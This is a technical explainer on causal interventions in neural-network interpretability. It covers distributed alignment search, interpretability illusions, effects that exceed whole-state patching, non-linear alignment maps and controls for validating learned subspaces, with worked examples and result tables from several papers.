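Swapping the coordinate along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect as swapping neuron 3, although the direction doesn't involve neuron 3. The two inputs differ along this direction only because neuron 1 differs. The swap spreads that difference over neurons 1 and 2 and moves neuron 2 to 2, a value it doesn't have on any input. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the swap creates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

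This can happen in many ways in feed-forward blocks. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden state cannot affect anything later.

### The case in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. The S-inhibition heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers use that signal. Earlier work had found that the block contributes little.

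They used DAS to train one direction in this block's hidden state and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They measured how much a swap reduces the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one. A 100% reduction gives the two names equal logits, and a negative figure means the swap increased the difference. The test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

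| What is copied from the source run | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Block: whole hidden state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Block: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Block: learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: learned direction without the part name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

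In the block, the learned direction has a sizeable effect, while copying the whole hidden state slightly helps the model get the answer right. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output eliminates most of the effect. The same pattern occurs in the three-neuron network.

The direction in the residual stream passes the same test. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues conclude that DAS can find both real and illusory directions. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because earlier components can't bypass it at the last token. They also recommend checking which components write to and read from a direction.

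They expect illusory directions to be common. Suppose two components communicate a feature through the residual stream, with an unused feed-forward block between them. The block's hidden state will usually vary with the feature along some disconnected direction, and another direction will be able to write the feature to the stream. Combining the two gives a direction along which a swap has an effect, whatever the block normally does. In one test, they replaced the block's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, which is good evidence that a swap can work without the block's trained weights.

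They found a similar pattern in factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, swapping one direction in a feed-forward block could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part, and copying the block's whole hidden state did almost nothing. They also showed that such swaps are closely related to a common method for editing facts by changing a block's weights. This may explain why these edits can work in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

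### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that inputs naturally vary along some directions that later layers ignore, and that a direction that faithfully represents a variable can have a component along those directions.

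They show that the test for illusions can reject even neuron 3 in the small network. Neuron 3's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test would classify the neuron as illusory.

This result depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length one. The original test patches the subspace that the remainder spans, which requires rescaling the remainder to (0, 2, 1)/√5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but here rescaling removes it. The patched state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. But the remainder of (1, 1, 0)/√2 rescales to the same direction, so the test then accepts both neuron 3 and the illusory direction. With or without rescaling, the test doesn't separate the two in this network.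 The GPT-2 result is more informative, because the block has 768 outputs instead of one and the test gives different results there.

The second objection is that 4.2% accuracy means DAS failed to find anything in the block. The logit difference can fall by a large fraction without changing any answers. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the right name is still more likely. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

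The reply also criticises the factual recall experiment for training each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, and many directions can do that. The objection is strong, for the same reason that one pair was not enough in the two-neuron example. It doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which trained on varied pairs and tested on new sentences.

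The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment and reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the block. They also traced the position signal to the attention heads in layer 8, whose combined output gave 48%. Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

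The two groups still disagree about what such an effect would mean if it were well established. Wu and colleagues would treat it as evidence of hidden causal structure. Makelov and colleagues accept that the block could contain two real signals that cancel, like the two diagonal directions in the table, whose effects are +4 and −4. They think this is unlikely because the same cancellation would have to occur in every unused block between two communicating components. The definition of an indirect effect can't settle the disagreement, since a swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 does have an indirect effect of 4.

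### Why a part can exceed the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ask a question that is easier to answer: when does a part have more effect than the whole, and by how much? Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the slope of the output with respect to the state, taken halfway between the two. To first order, swapping a direction d of length one has the effect

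effect(d) ≈ (w · d)(d · Δ).

The first factor is how much the output changes per unit of movement along d, and the second is how far the swap moves the state along d. If d₁, d₂ and so on form a complete set of perpendicular directions, their effects add up to w · Δ, the first-order effect of copying the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the others have a negative total effect. This is true of any such set of directions, trained or not.

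For several pairs, the average effect of a direction d is dᵀMd, where M is the average of ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ). The trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the whole-state effect. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of M are the largest and smallest average effects that any single direction can have, and the matching eigenvectors are the directions that produce them.

In the two-neuron network, y = h₁ + h₂, so w = (1, 1). On the first pair, the state goes from (3, 1) to (2, 6), so Δ = (−1, 5) and

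M = [[−1, 2], [2, 5]].

The diagonal entries, −1 and +5, are the effects of patching each neuron, and the trace, 4, is the total effect. The eigenvalues are 5.61 and −1.61. These values are exact because this network is linear.

| Perpendicular directions | First effect | Second effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 and neuron 2 | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| 45° and 135° | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 73.2° and 163.2° | 5.61 | −1.61 | 4 |

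An objective that always rewards a larger effect therefore turns the learned direction from 45° to 73.2°. Swapping along that direction moves the state to (4.30, 5.30) and the output to 9.61, compared with an output of 8 on the source input. The swap raises neuron 1 by 1.30, whereas the source input lowers it by 1. Swapping along the perpendicular direction lowers neuron 1 by 2.30, which causes the negative effect.

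The angle of 73.2° is halfway between the direction the output depends on (45°) and the direction in which the state changes (101.3°). Each of those two directions has an effect of exactly 4, so both solved the squared-error problem on this pair. A direction between them has a larger effect because it combines the output's dependence on one with the state's movement along the other. The illusory direction in the three-neuron network works the same way. Its effect only equals that of the whole state, but the best direction in that network would have an effect of 8.3, about twice as much.

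More pairs don't necessarily solve the problem. With the second pair, whose source state is (6, 2), the squared error has its only minimum at 45°. Maximising the average effect instead gives 58.3°, with effects of 5.13 on the first pair and 3.34 on the second. The average is 4.24, so the excess is smaller, but the direction is still wrong.

Cross-entropy, the usual DAS loss, works much like an objective that rewards larger effects until the model is nearly certain of the intended answer. The loss keeps falling as that answer becomes more probable, even after swapping the learned part has as much effect as swapping the whole state.

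### Results at the last state

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this on the final layer's output at the last token, where patching the whole state gives exactly the total effect. For each of 90 language tasks, they trained one direction in each of 14 models, which ranged from 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

In 1,124 of the 1,168 task-model combinations kept, some direction could have an effect significantly larger than the total effect. The direction learned by DAS with cross-entropy did so in 1,096 of them. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model.

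One example uses film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model whose state has 896 numbers. The base and source reviews differ in two words, such as "sweet" and "cherished", which affect whether the model calls the film "great" or "terrible". Intervening on the learned direction changed the log odds of these answers 2.98 times as much as changing the whole input did. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 for the same task.

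They then changed only the objective, keeping the initial directions, network, data and kind of swap the same. With a squared error whose target was each pair's total effect, the learned part's effect ended up a median of 3.0% from the total effect, so most of the excess must have come from the original objective.

The geometry predicts how large the excess can be. If the output depends on one direction that all pairs share, and that direction makes an angle θ with the average change in the state, the largest effect of a single direction is

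½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the whole-state effect. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, for which the formula gives 3.3. Measured before training, the angle predicted the largest effect to within a median of 2.1–5.6%, depending on the model. The main exception was Gemma-2-9B, which limits the size of its logits and therefore fits the first-order theory less well.

The excess might instead mean that DAS had isolated a variable whose effect another feature partly cancels. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this on subject–verb agreement, where the original pairs changed the noun as well as its number. When they changed only the number, DAS still had a median effect of 1.20–2.14 times the total effect. Changing only the noun had an average effect of zero, so the noun wasn't cancelling part of the effect of number.

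New test examples do not remove the excess either. It remained in all 13 cases of the two-name IOI task with new templates, and in 223 of the 224 cases with new RAVEL prompts where an excess was possible. But it often disappeared when the test sentences were constructed differently from the training sentences. Testing on ordinary held-out pairs can therefore show that a direction generalises, but not that its effect comes from the network's own computation.

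### Results inside the network

Most sites inside a network carry only part of the total effect, so the comparison requires measuring the whole-state effect at each site. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it at 18,221 sites in six models with up to a billion parameters. At 16,489 of these sites (about 90%), DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching, by a median of 0.14 times the total effect.

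A single-site patch can miss a contribution that depends on another token. The reference for each site is therefore the larger of its effect when patched alone and the effect it adds when patched together with one other region of the same layer. DAS still exceeded this reference at 15,998 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS had a significant positive effect but whole-state patching did not, even when combined with another region. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times the total effect, though a tenth were above 0.43.

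Much of the excess came from changes in attention. In the film review, copying the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 produced 0.09 of the total effect, while swapping one learned direction produced 0.86. The swap made later heads attend more from the end of the sentence to "cherished". When the researchers held all later attention patterns at their base values, the learned effect fell to 0.09.

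Across all sites, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the whole-state effect. This resembles a dormant pathway, since the swap gives influence to a part of the state that normally has little. The geometry of the direction accounts for the excess at the last state, where later attention can't explain it.

The result of changing the objective depended on the target. When the learned part was trained with squared error to match the total effect, its effect still exceeded the whole-state effect by a median of 0.09 times the total effect, close to the 0.11 for cross-entropy. That target required one site to produce the effect of the entire input. When the target was the site's own whole-state effect, the learned effect followed it closely.

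The last result shows that the objective controls the effect's size, but not that the trained direction is correct, because the target already contained the answer. The difference between the average states of two classes gives better evidence, since this direction was not trained on effects. Excluding IOI, where the method doesn't apply, its effects added up to 0.88 times those of the whole state. The direction halfway between this one and the average slope of the output gave 2.11 times. So a direction can have more effect than the whole state without any training, if it combines what the input changes with what the output responds to.

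### Another reading of CausalGym

CausalGym, a benchmark by Arora and colleagues (2024), ranks methods by how strongly their swaps change a model's predictions on 29 linguistic tasks, and DAS ranks first. The benchmark includes whole-state patching as a baseline. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the published scores and found that, at every model size, the median score for DAS was 2.1–3.1 times that for whole-state patching.

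They also found an error in the released code, which swaps the base and source token positions and affects 19 of the 29 tasks. On the other ten, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in only 76 of 600. After correcting the code, they retrained DAS at five model sizes, and it still beat whole-state patching on all 19 affected tasks.

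In six models, DAS's lead over whole-state patching came almost entirely from larger effects at the same sites, not from finding better sites. Researchers rebuilt the maps in these models and compared the two methods at the sites where DAS did best. There, DAS's effect exceeded that of whole-state patching by 1.02–1.08 times the gap in overall scores. CausalGym's path for words such as "any", which depend on an earlier "no", held up in this comparison in the model they checked. The results therefore cast more doubt on the benchmark's ranking than on its account of where the information travels.

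CausalGym reports that DAS finds effects even in untrained models, which is a reason for caution. It subtracts each method's score on a control task with arbitrary labels from its score on the real task. After this correction, the median ratio of DAS to whole-state patching was above 1 only in the two smallest of nine models.

Accuracy-based benchmarks can hide the same problem. A stronger effect cannot raise IIA when whole-state patching already gets every pair right, but if some pairs are still wrong, an inflated effect can change their answers and raise it. At the last state, DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching in 555 of the 1,103 cases where its effect exceeded the total effect.

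### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose reporting every learned effect beside the whole-state effect at the same site:

1. Measure the whole-state effect, alone and with one other region of the layer, and keep the better result with its confidence interval.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
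3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention held fixed. The whole check needs at most five patched runs per pair, and their software library, OwnEffect, carries it out. The table gives some of their results in Qwen2.5-0.5B as multiples of the total effect. The first four rows are from the film review, and the last is from a prompt about a doctor.

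| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state reference | Ratio | Share removed by fixing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Last state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | – | 88% |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | – | 12% |

A ratio below 1, as at "sweet", is not evidence against a method, because the reference may include a contribution from a second region. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that a direction is right either. In the two-neuron network, the direction at 101.3° passes the check on the first pair but fails it on the second. Conversely, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated lowers the logit difference by more than the whole state does, although its links to known heads suggest that it carries the position signal. The check measures the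 size of an effect, so it can't replace evidence about which components use the direction.

Comparing a learned part with the whole state also requires pairs of inputs on which the intended answer is the source input's own answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz use such pairs. In MIB's multiple-choice task, however, swapping only the answer's position should give B on a pair where the source's answer is R. Whole-state patching should fail on that pair because it also copies the source's letters, so a learned part may do better only because it leaves the letters unchanged.

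They state several other limitations. The theory is a first-order approximation, and its predictions ranked sites inside the network by their excess only moderately well. At 4,894 sites, at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly through attention. The experiments inside the network swapped only one direction at a time and tested the larger models on only three tasks. All the models were base models, not trained to follow instructions. The reference patches only the last token of a region and adds at most one other region, so it can miss effects that need several tokens together.

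### Consequences for the smallest mediator

These results suggest a problem for minimality, though the experiments did not test this directly. If a subspace only has to reach a minimum effect, a single direction with an inflated effect can qualify even when the network's own one-dimensional contribution would be too small. At "cherished", a single learned direction would meet a threshold of 80% of the total effect, even though copying all 896 dimensions there produces only 9%.

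Setting the threshold as a fraction of the whole state's effect at the same site doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a state has three neurons and neuron 3 never changes. On half the pairs, neuron 1 rises by 2 and the output measure is 3h₁ + 4h₃. On the other half, neuron 2 rises by 2 and the measure is 3h₂. The whole-state effect is 6 on every pair. Any single direction made from neurons 1 and 2 has an average effect of 3, or 50% of the whole-state effect, so a threshold of 60% should require two dimensions.

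But the direction (2, 0, 1)/√5 also moves neuron 3. Its effect is 8 on the first half of the pairs and 0 on the second. The average is 4, or 67%, so this one dimension still passes the threshold.

A better criterion would require the effect on each pair to be close to the whole-state effect and would count overshooting as an error. MIB's CMD score evaluates circuits in a similar way. The per-pair criterion would reject both the direction at "cherished" and the one in the three-neuron example. It is suitable only where the whole-state effect is the intended one, and it still needs varied pairs to rule out directions that fit by accident.

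Swapping more dimensions doesn't avoid inflation. Tanyel and Ayvaz still found it with up to 64 dimensions at the last state. On IOI with twenty names, no single direction reached the total effect, but subspaces of 16 or more dimensions exceeded it in every model. A sweep over the number of dimensions k can therefore reach its threshold at too small a k, so each size needs to be compared separately with the whole state.

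### Departures from natural states

An intervention can also give misleading results if it puts the network in a state that no ordinary input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle. Some swaps of individual coordinates will produce states outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with those coordinates.

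The study also measured departures in practice with three methods: patching along an average difference, reconstructing states with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. Such a departure is harmless to a claim about the output if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. For example, changing neuron 1 in Makelov and colleagues' network never affects the output. A departure is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, as changing neuron 2 does, or changes behaviour in a way that the experimenter's tests miss. A departure that is harmless to one claim can still undermine another, such as a claim about how a particular weight contributes.

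Grant and colleagues add a counterfactual latent loss to the training objective to keep patched states closer to natural ones. In Wu and colleagues' Boundless DAS experiment on a seven-billion-parameter model, the loss reduced departures from natural states without lowering accuracy. A version that acts only on the causal dimensions improved results on unfamiliar inputs in artificial tasks. Grant and colleagues describe the method as a first step.

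Keeping states natural may not remove an inflated effect. A DAS swap never moves the state further than whole-state patching does, so the resulting state can look ordinary in scale. On the first pair of the two-neuron example, the inflated state (4.30, 5.30) is 2.4 from the nearer of the two original states, while the correct patch, (5, 3), is 2.8 away. Two states are far too few to define a natural distribution, but the example shows that a state's distance from the originals doesn't determine whether its effect is inflated.

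CDAS, a variant of DAS by Bao and colleagues (2026), uses a different training target. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, training makes the model's whole next-token distribution match the distribution on the source input, so a higher probability for the intended answer is not always better. In their tests at the last state, the median effect of CDAS was 0.91–1.06 times the total effect, depending on the model, but individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95.

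CDAS helped much less inside the network. At 4,630 sites, whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even with a second region. CDAS had a positive effect significantly larger than that of whole-state patching at 3,720 of these sites, and cross-entropy did at 4,300. CDAS uses the output for the entire source input as its target, so training still rewards a site for producing effects that the network normally produces elsewhere.

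## How flexible the learned map may be

DAS can give misleading results even though it only rotates the state. Researchers sometimes want more flexible maps because a rotation cannot isolate a variable that a network stores in, for example, a vector's length. But a flexible enough map can make almost any causal model appear to fit almost any network.

### Swapping through an invertible map

An alignment map φ translates a state into another list of numbers of the same length. The intervention works as in DAS, with φ in place of the rotation:

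ĥ = φ⁻¹[(1 − m) ⊙ φ(h_b) + m ⊙ φ(h_s)]

As before, m marks the coordinates to swap, and φ⁻¹ translates the result back into a state. The map φ only has to be invertible, so that each translated list comes from exactly one state.

Invertibility is a weak requirement. Suppose a two-neuron network computes y = h₁ + h₂, with base state (3, 1) and source state (2, 6), and a false causal model predicts that swapping some variable will raise the output to 100. Let the learned map φ send the base state to (1, 1) and the source state to (2, 2). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (2, 1), which is not the code of either input, so φ⁻¹ can send it to (50, 50), making the output 100. A smooth invertible map can do this, and another could produce any other output. A rotation can't, because swapping one direction between these two states raises the output by at most 5.61.

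### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the same trick works for whole networks and algorithms. They make five assumptions:

1. **The inputs are countable.** One could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with texts or digital images.
2. **Different inputs always give different states, at every layer.** They prove that this almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if activations are exact real numbers. They also found no collisions in the small networks they tested.
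3. **Every answer stays within reach.** At each layer, some state makes the network give that answer without a tie. Language models may have a few tokens that they can never output, but this seems to be rare in practice.
4. **The network is large enough.** It has room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
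5. **The network solves the task.**

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task has a set of invertible maps, one per layer, that gives an IIA of 100%. The proof constructs the map for a layer in three steps:

1. Give every ordinary state a code in which each coordinate, taken alone, identifies the input. Such codes exist because there are more real numbers than inputs.
2. List the mixed codes that swaps can produce. In each one, the swapped coordinates identify the source inputs and the others identify the base input, so the code determines what the algorithm would output.
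3. Send each mixed code back to an unused state from which the network gives that output. There are always enough of these states, because a small change to a state doesn't alter a clear winner.

In this construction, the inverse map φ⁻¹, rather than the network, does all of the algorithm's intermediate work, like a table that lists the right answer for every combination of inputs. Without a swap, φ⁻¹ undoes φ and the network gives its ordinary answer, which is why the proof needs the fifth assumption.

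### Results on trained and random networks

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find such a map from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could. They used a reversible residual network as the non-linear map. Each layer adds a learned function of one part of the vector to another part, so subtracting that function's output undoes the layer exactly.

They first tested a trained network with three layers of 16 neurons on the hierarchical equality task. With rotations, IIA for the two comparisons fell substantially in the third layer, as it had in the original DAS experiment. With a ten-layer non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The earlier finding that the comparisons fade from the later layers therefore depends on using a linear map. In a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80%, where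 chance is about 50%.

For one variable, the identity of the first object, IIA stayed around 50% with neurons, rotations and the non-linear map. Further tests suggested that the state does encode the object but that the non-linear map was too small to use it, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem.

The second task was IOI, in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was introduced first or second. The two smallest models never learned this task. Yet non-linear maps at the middle layer reached 100% IIA in randomly initialised models of every size. Scores were lower in the two smallest models after training, perhaps because their states had become too similar to one another.

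The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the randomly initialized one. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and a rotation came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. No alignment map can correct the answers a random network gives without a swap. But a swap between two different inputs creates a mixed code, which the map can send to a state that happens to produce the right answer.

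### What the theorem refutes, and the replies

The result means that a perfect IIA under an unrestricted map does not show that a network implements an algorithm. The network may still implement it, and a high IIA with a rotation may still be informative. Sutter and colleagues say that restricting the map to linear functions avoids the general result, but a linear map may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly. They call this trade-off the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

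The most obvious reply, which the paper itself makes, is that the proof describes extreme overfitting. The constructed map needs perfect information about the network and all the inputs. The trained maps did generalise to held-out examples of the same kind. But IIA was low when the IOI test sentences used names absent from training, so the maps for IOI are poor evidence of a general mechanism.

Philosophers have faced a similar problem since the 1960s. On early accounts, a physical system implements a computation if some mapping matches the system's successive states to the computation's. Critics objected that such mappings are too easy to find. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask which mappings should count, and warn that lax rules could allow too many claims about what a system represents. They argue that the question is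 best explored through generalisation and prediction.

One of their examples suggests that generalisation alone can't settle the question. A circuit takes two pairs of inputs and stores two facts about them. The first, d₁, is 1 if the first pair matches. The second, d₂, is the final answer, which is 1 if both pairs match or neither does. The circuit outputs d₂, so changing d₁ doesn't affect the output. The same facts can be recoded as b₁, which equals d₁, and b₂, which is 1 if d₁ and d₂ are equal and 0 if they differ. This means b₂ records whether the second pair matches.

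Suppose only the first pair matches, so (d₁, d₂) = (1, 0) and (b₁, b₂) = (1, 0). Swapping in b₁ = 0 from another input gives (b₁, b₂) = (0, 0), which means neither pair matches. Translating back gives (d₁, d₂) = (0, 1), and the circuit outputs 1, as the two-step algorithm predicts. Copying d₁ directly would have left the output at 0. The recoding is small and works on every possible input, but the map itself combines the two comparisons. Something similar could explain why a non-linear map found both comparisons in the last layer of the equality network.

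### Two non-linear entries on MIB

The 2025 shared task on MIB received two non-linear variants of DAS, both from the same team. In one of them, the mixed features x pass through a small feed-forward network during training:

h = GELU(W_u x)
x̂ = tanh(W_d h)

W_u and W_d are trained matrices, GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU, and tanh squashes each number into the range −1 to 1. The other variant, orthogonal, omits the feed-forward network and applies only the tanh. The table gives the average IIA (in per cent) that Arad and colleagues report, with the best layer in brackets.

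| Variable and model | DAS | Tanh only | Feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country, Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language, Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Answer position, multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Answer position, multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| Answer letter, multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
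| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

The gains are large for facts about cities and small for multiple choice. The team entered only the tanh variant for the carried digit, and it did no better than DAS. This is mildly reassuring, because a map that could construct any variable should have been able to construct a carry.

Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and ask for more controls. It is unclear how far the theorem applies here. They say the feed-forward network operates only during training, so the final test may use an ordinary rotation that was found through a different training process. If so, these entries show that DAS can miss good rotations, rather than provide evidence of non-linear variables. The tanh variant's similar scores fit this reading but don't establish it.

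### Spurious features under linear maps

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, argues that linear maps can also mislead. Its example is a hypothetical language model that correctly uses a noun's number to choose between "is" and "are". An added neuron encodes the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", but has no outgoing connections, so it can't change the model's behaviour. Yet a learned direction that combines this neuron with the model's own direction for number can make gender appear to control the verb.

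Suppose the number coordinate is −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and the verb changes when this coordinate crosses zero. With gender listed first, "the man" gives the state (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1). Swapping the component along (1, 1)/√2 from "the woman" into "the man" moves the state to (0, 0), where number has reached zero but not crossed it. A rotation can move number by at most half the gap in gender, so if gender took the values −2 and +2, the same swap would move number to +1 and produce "are".

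A general linear map doesn't have this limit. When it swaps one coordinate, it reads the difference between the states along one direction, r, and writes along another, a:

ĥ = h_b + a rᵀ(h_s − h_b), with rᵀa = 1.

A rotation forces r and a to be the same. Without that restriction, r = (1, 0) and a = (1, 2) move the state from (−1, −1) to (1, 3), which is clearly plural. Copying the whole state would have left the verb singular, so we can detect this case by comparing the two interventions.

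*Parasite Features* defines a parasite feature as a spurious link between a direction that separates the inputs and an unrelated one that steers the output. Unlike the dormant neuron in Makelov and colleagues' example, the steering direction is active in normal use. The paper reports finding parasite features with DAS in syntactic agreement and two-digit addition. These experiments used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, so they bear less directly on standard DAS. The definition also requires the two directions to operate independently in the model, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues admit that this independence is hard to define.

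### When two maps describe the same mediator

Two successful searches can return different coordinates, and sometimes the difference doesn't matter. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) work out which changes of coordinates are harmless. They start from a representation already divided into blocks of coordinates, one for each variable in the causal model, and consider interventions that set entire blocks.

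Zaghw and colleagues prove that a change of representation preserves every causal abstraction that uses a given set of blocks if it recodes each block separately, by any invertible function, and then perhaps rearranges the coordinates. They also prove that any other change breaks at least one of these abstractions. If the coordinates are rearranged, the experimenter must keep track of where each block's coordinates have gone.

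Their counterexample has two binary variables, each in its own block. It replaces (x₁, x₂) with (y₁, y₂) = (x₁ XOR x₂, x₂). Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, because x₁ is 0 exactly when y₁ and y₂ are equal. The intervention used to write a constant into one block, but now what it writes depends on the other block. The new coordinates contain the same information, but x₁ no longer has its own block.

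A change outside the class can still preserve a particular abstraction. For example, a causal model might use only x₁ XOR x₂ from the block (x₁, x₂) and x₃ XOR x₄ from the block (x₃, x₄). XORing x₃ into both x₁ and x₂ mixes the blocks, but the two x₃ terms cancel in x₁ XOR x₂, so both of the model's variables keep their values.

DAS leaves the axes inside a subspace arbitrary, and the theorem shows that even bending them does no harm. Interpreting a single learned direction, such as the third of 16, is therefore unjustified without further evidence. But the boundary between the subspace and the rest of the state does matter.

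The theorem assumes an exact abstraction, so it can't show that a subspace is the only one that works. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even for a fixed pair of low-level and high-level models, the alignment is not unique. In the two-neuron network, the directions at 45° and 101.3° both fit the first pair, and no recoding within a block turns one into the other. A single successful search therefore supports calling the result "a mediator at this site, under this kind of map". Calling it "the mediator" also requires evidence that other searches end at the same subspace.

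### Controls for a learned map

Several controls can test whether the learned map is performing the computation attributed to the network. Each control should use the same kind of map, number of dimensions and amount of training as the original search.

In the random-network test, the experimenter repeats the search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the held-out IIA is similar there, the original score isn't evidence of anything the model learned, which counts against the claim. The non-linear maps for IOI in Pythia fail this test completely. A low score on the random network is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a parasite feature, because such a feature needs a direction that reliably steers the output, and the model may acquire one only through training.

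A deliberately wrong causal model is better for detecting parasite features. For a model of English, one could train the map to make the subject's gender control the number of the verb. If this works about as well as the claimed variable does, the claim loses most of its support. The wrong variable should be about as complex as the real one, because the failure to align the identity of the first object shows that a map can be too small for one variable and still flexible enough to create another.

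Shuffled labels serve the same purpose without requiring a plausible wrong theory. The experimenter can replace the predicted answers using an arbitrary but fixed rule, such as swapping the answers for certain values of the variable. If held-out accuracy is then clearly higher than with an intervention that does nothing, this counts against the claim, because the map must have supplied at least part of the rule. Shuffling the labels separately for every pair tests memorisation instead. No method can predict the held-out labels in this case, so the experimenter checks training accuracy. If it is high, the map can memorise that many pairs, and high training accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence for the claim.

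The experimenter can also freeze the map and test it on unseen types of input, such as new names, sentence templates or answer formats, after checking that the model still does the task on them. If the score falls to that of an intervention that does nothing, this counts against a general mechanism, though the subspace might still describe a narrower one. Passing the test isn't conclusive, because the gender neuron in the thought experiment would work in any sentence with "man" or "woman". This control detects maps that have memorised examples, while the control that uses a wrong causal model detects maps that have learned a general rule the network doesn't follow.

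To compare seeds, let R₁ and R₂ hold the k directions from two runs in a state of d dimensions. Their overlap is

(1/k) Σ (R₁ᵀR₂)ᵢⱼ²,

where the sum runs over all entries of the matrix. It is 1 for identical subspaces, whichever axes each run chose, and averages k/d for random ones. With 16 directions in a state of 4,096, the random value is about 0.004. If runs with equally good held-out scores overlap no more than this, the result counts against calling any of them "the" mediator. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that each one works. The runs might also differ only along directions in which the states never vary, so it helps to compare the patched states as well. High overlap doesn't prove that a direction is right, because an objective that inflates effects can favour the same wrong direction every time.

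Non-linear maps have no fixed directions to compare. Zaghw and colleagues demonstrate an alternative in a small synthetic experiment with two-block autoencoders. They fitted a simple map from each block in one autoencoder to each block in another, kept the pairing that predicted best, and used it to transfer an intervention. The transferred interventions came close to the intended result in all four recipient models, although the researchers had excluded six others for poor reconstruction. For alignment maps, failure to transfer between seeds would count against a shared mediator. The map fitted between blocks has to be simple, because in the construction of Sutter, Minder and colleagues every coordinate identifies the whole input, so a complex enough function could predict any block from any other.

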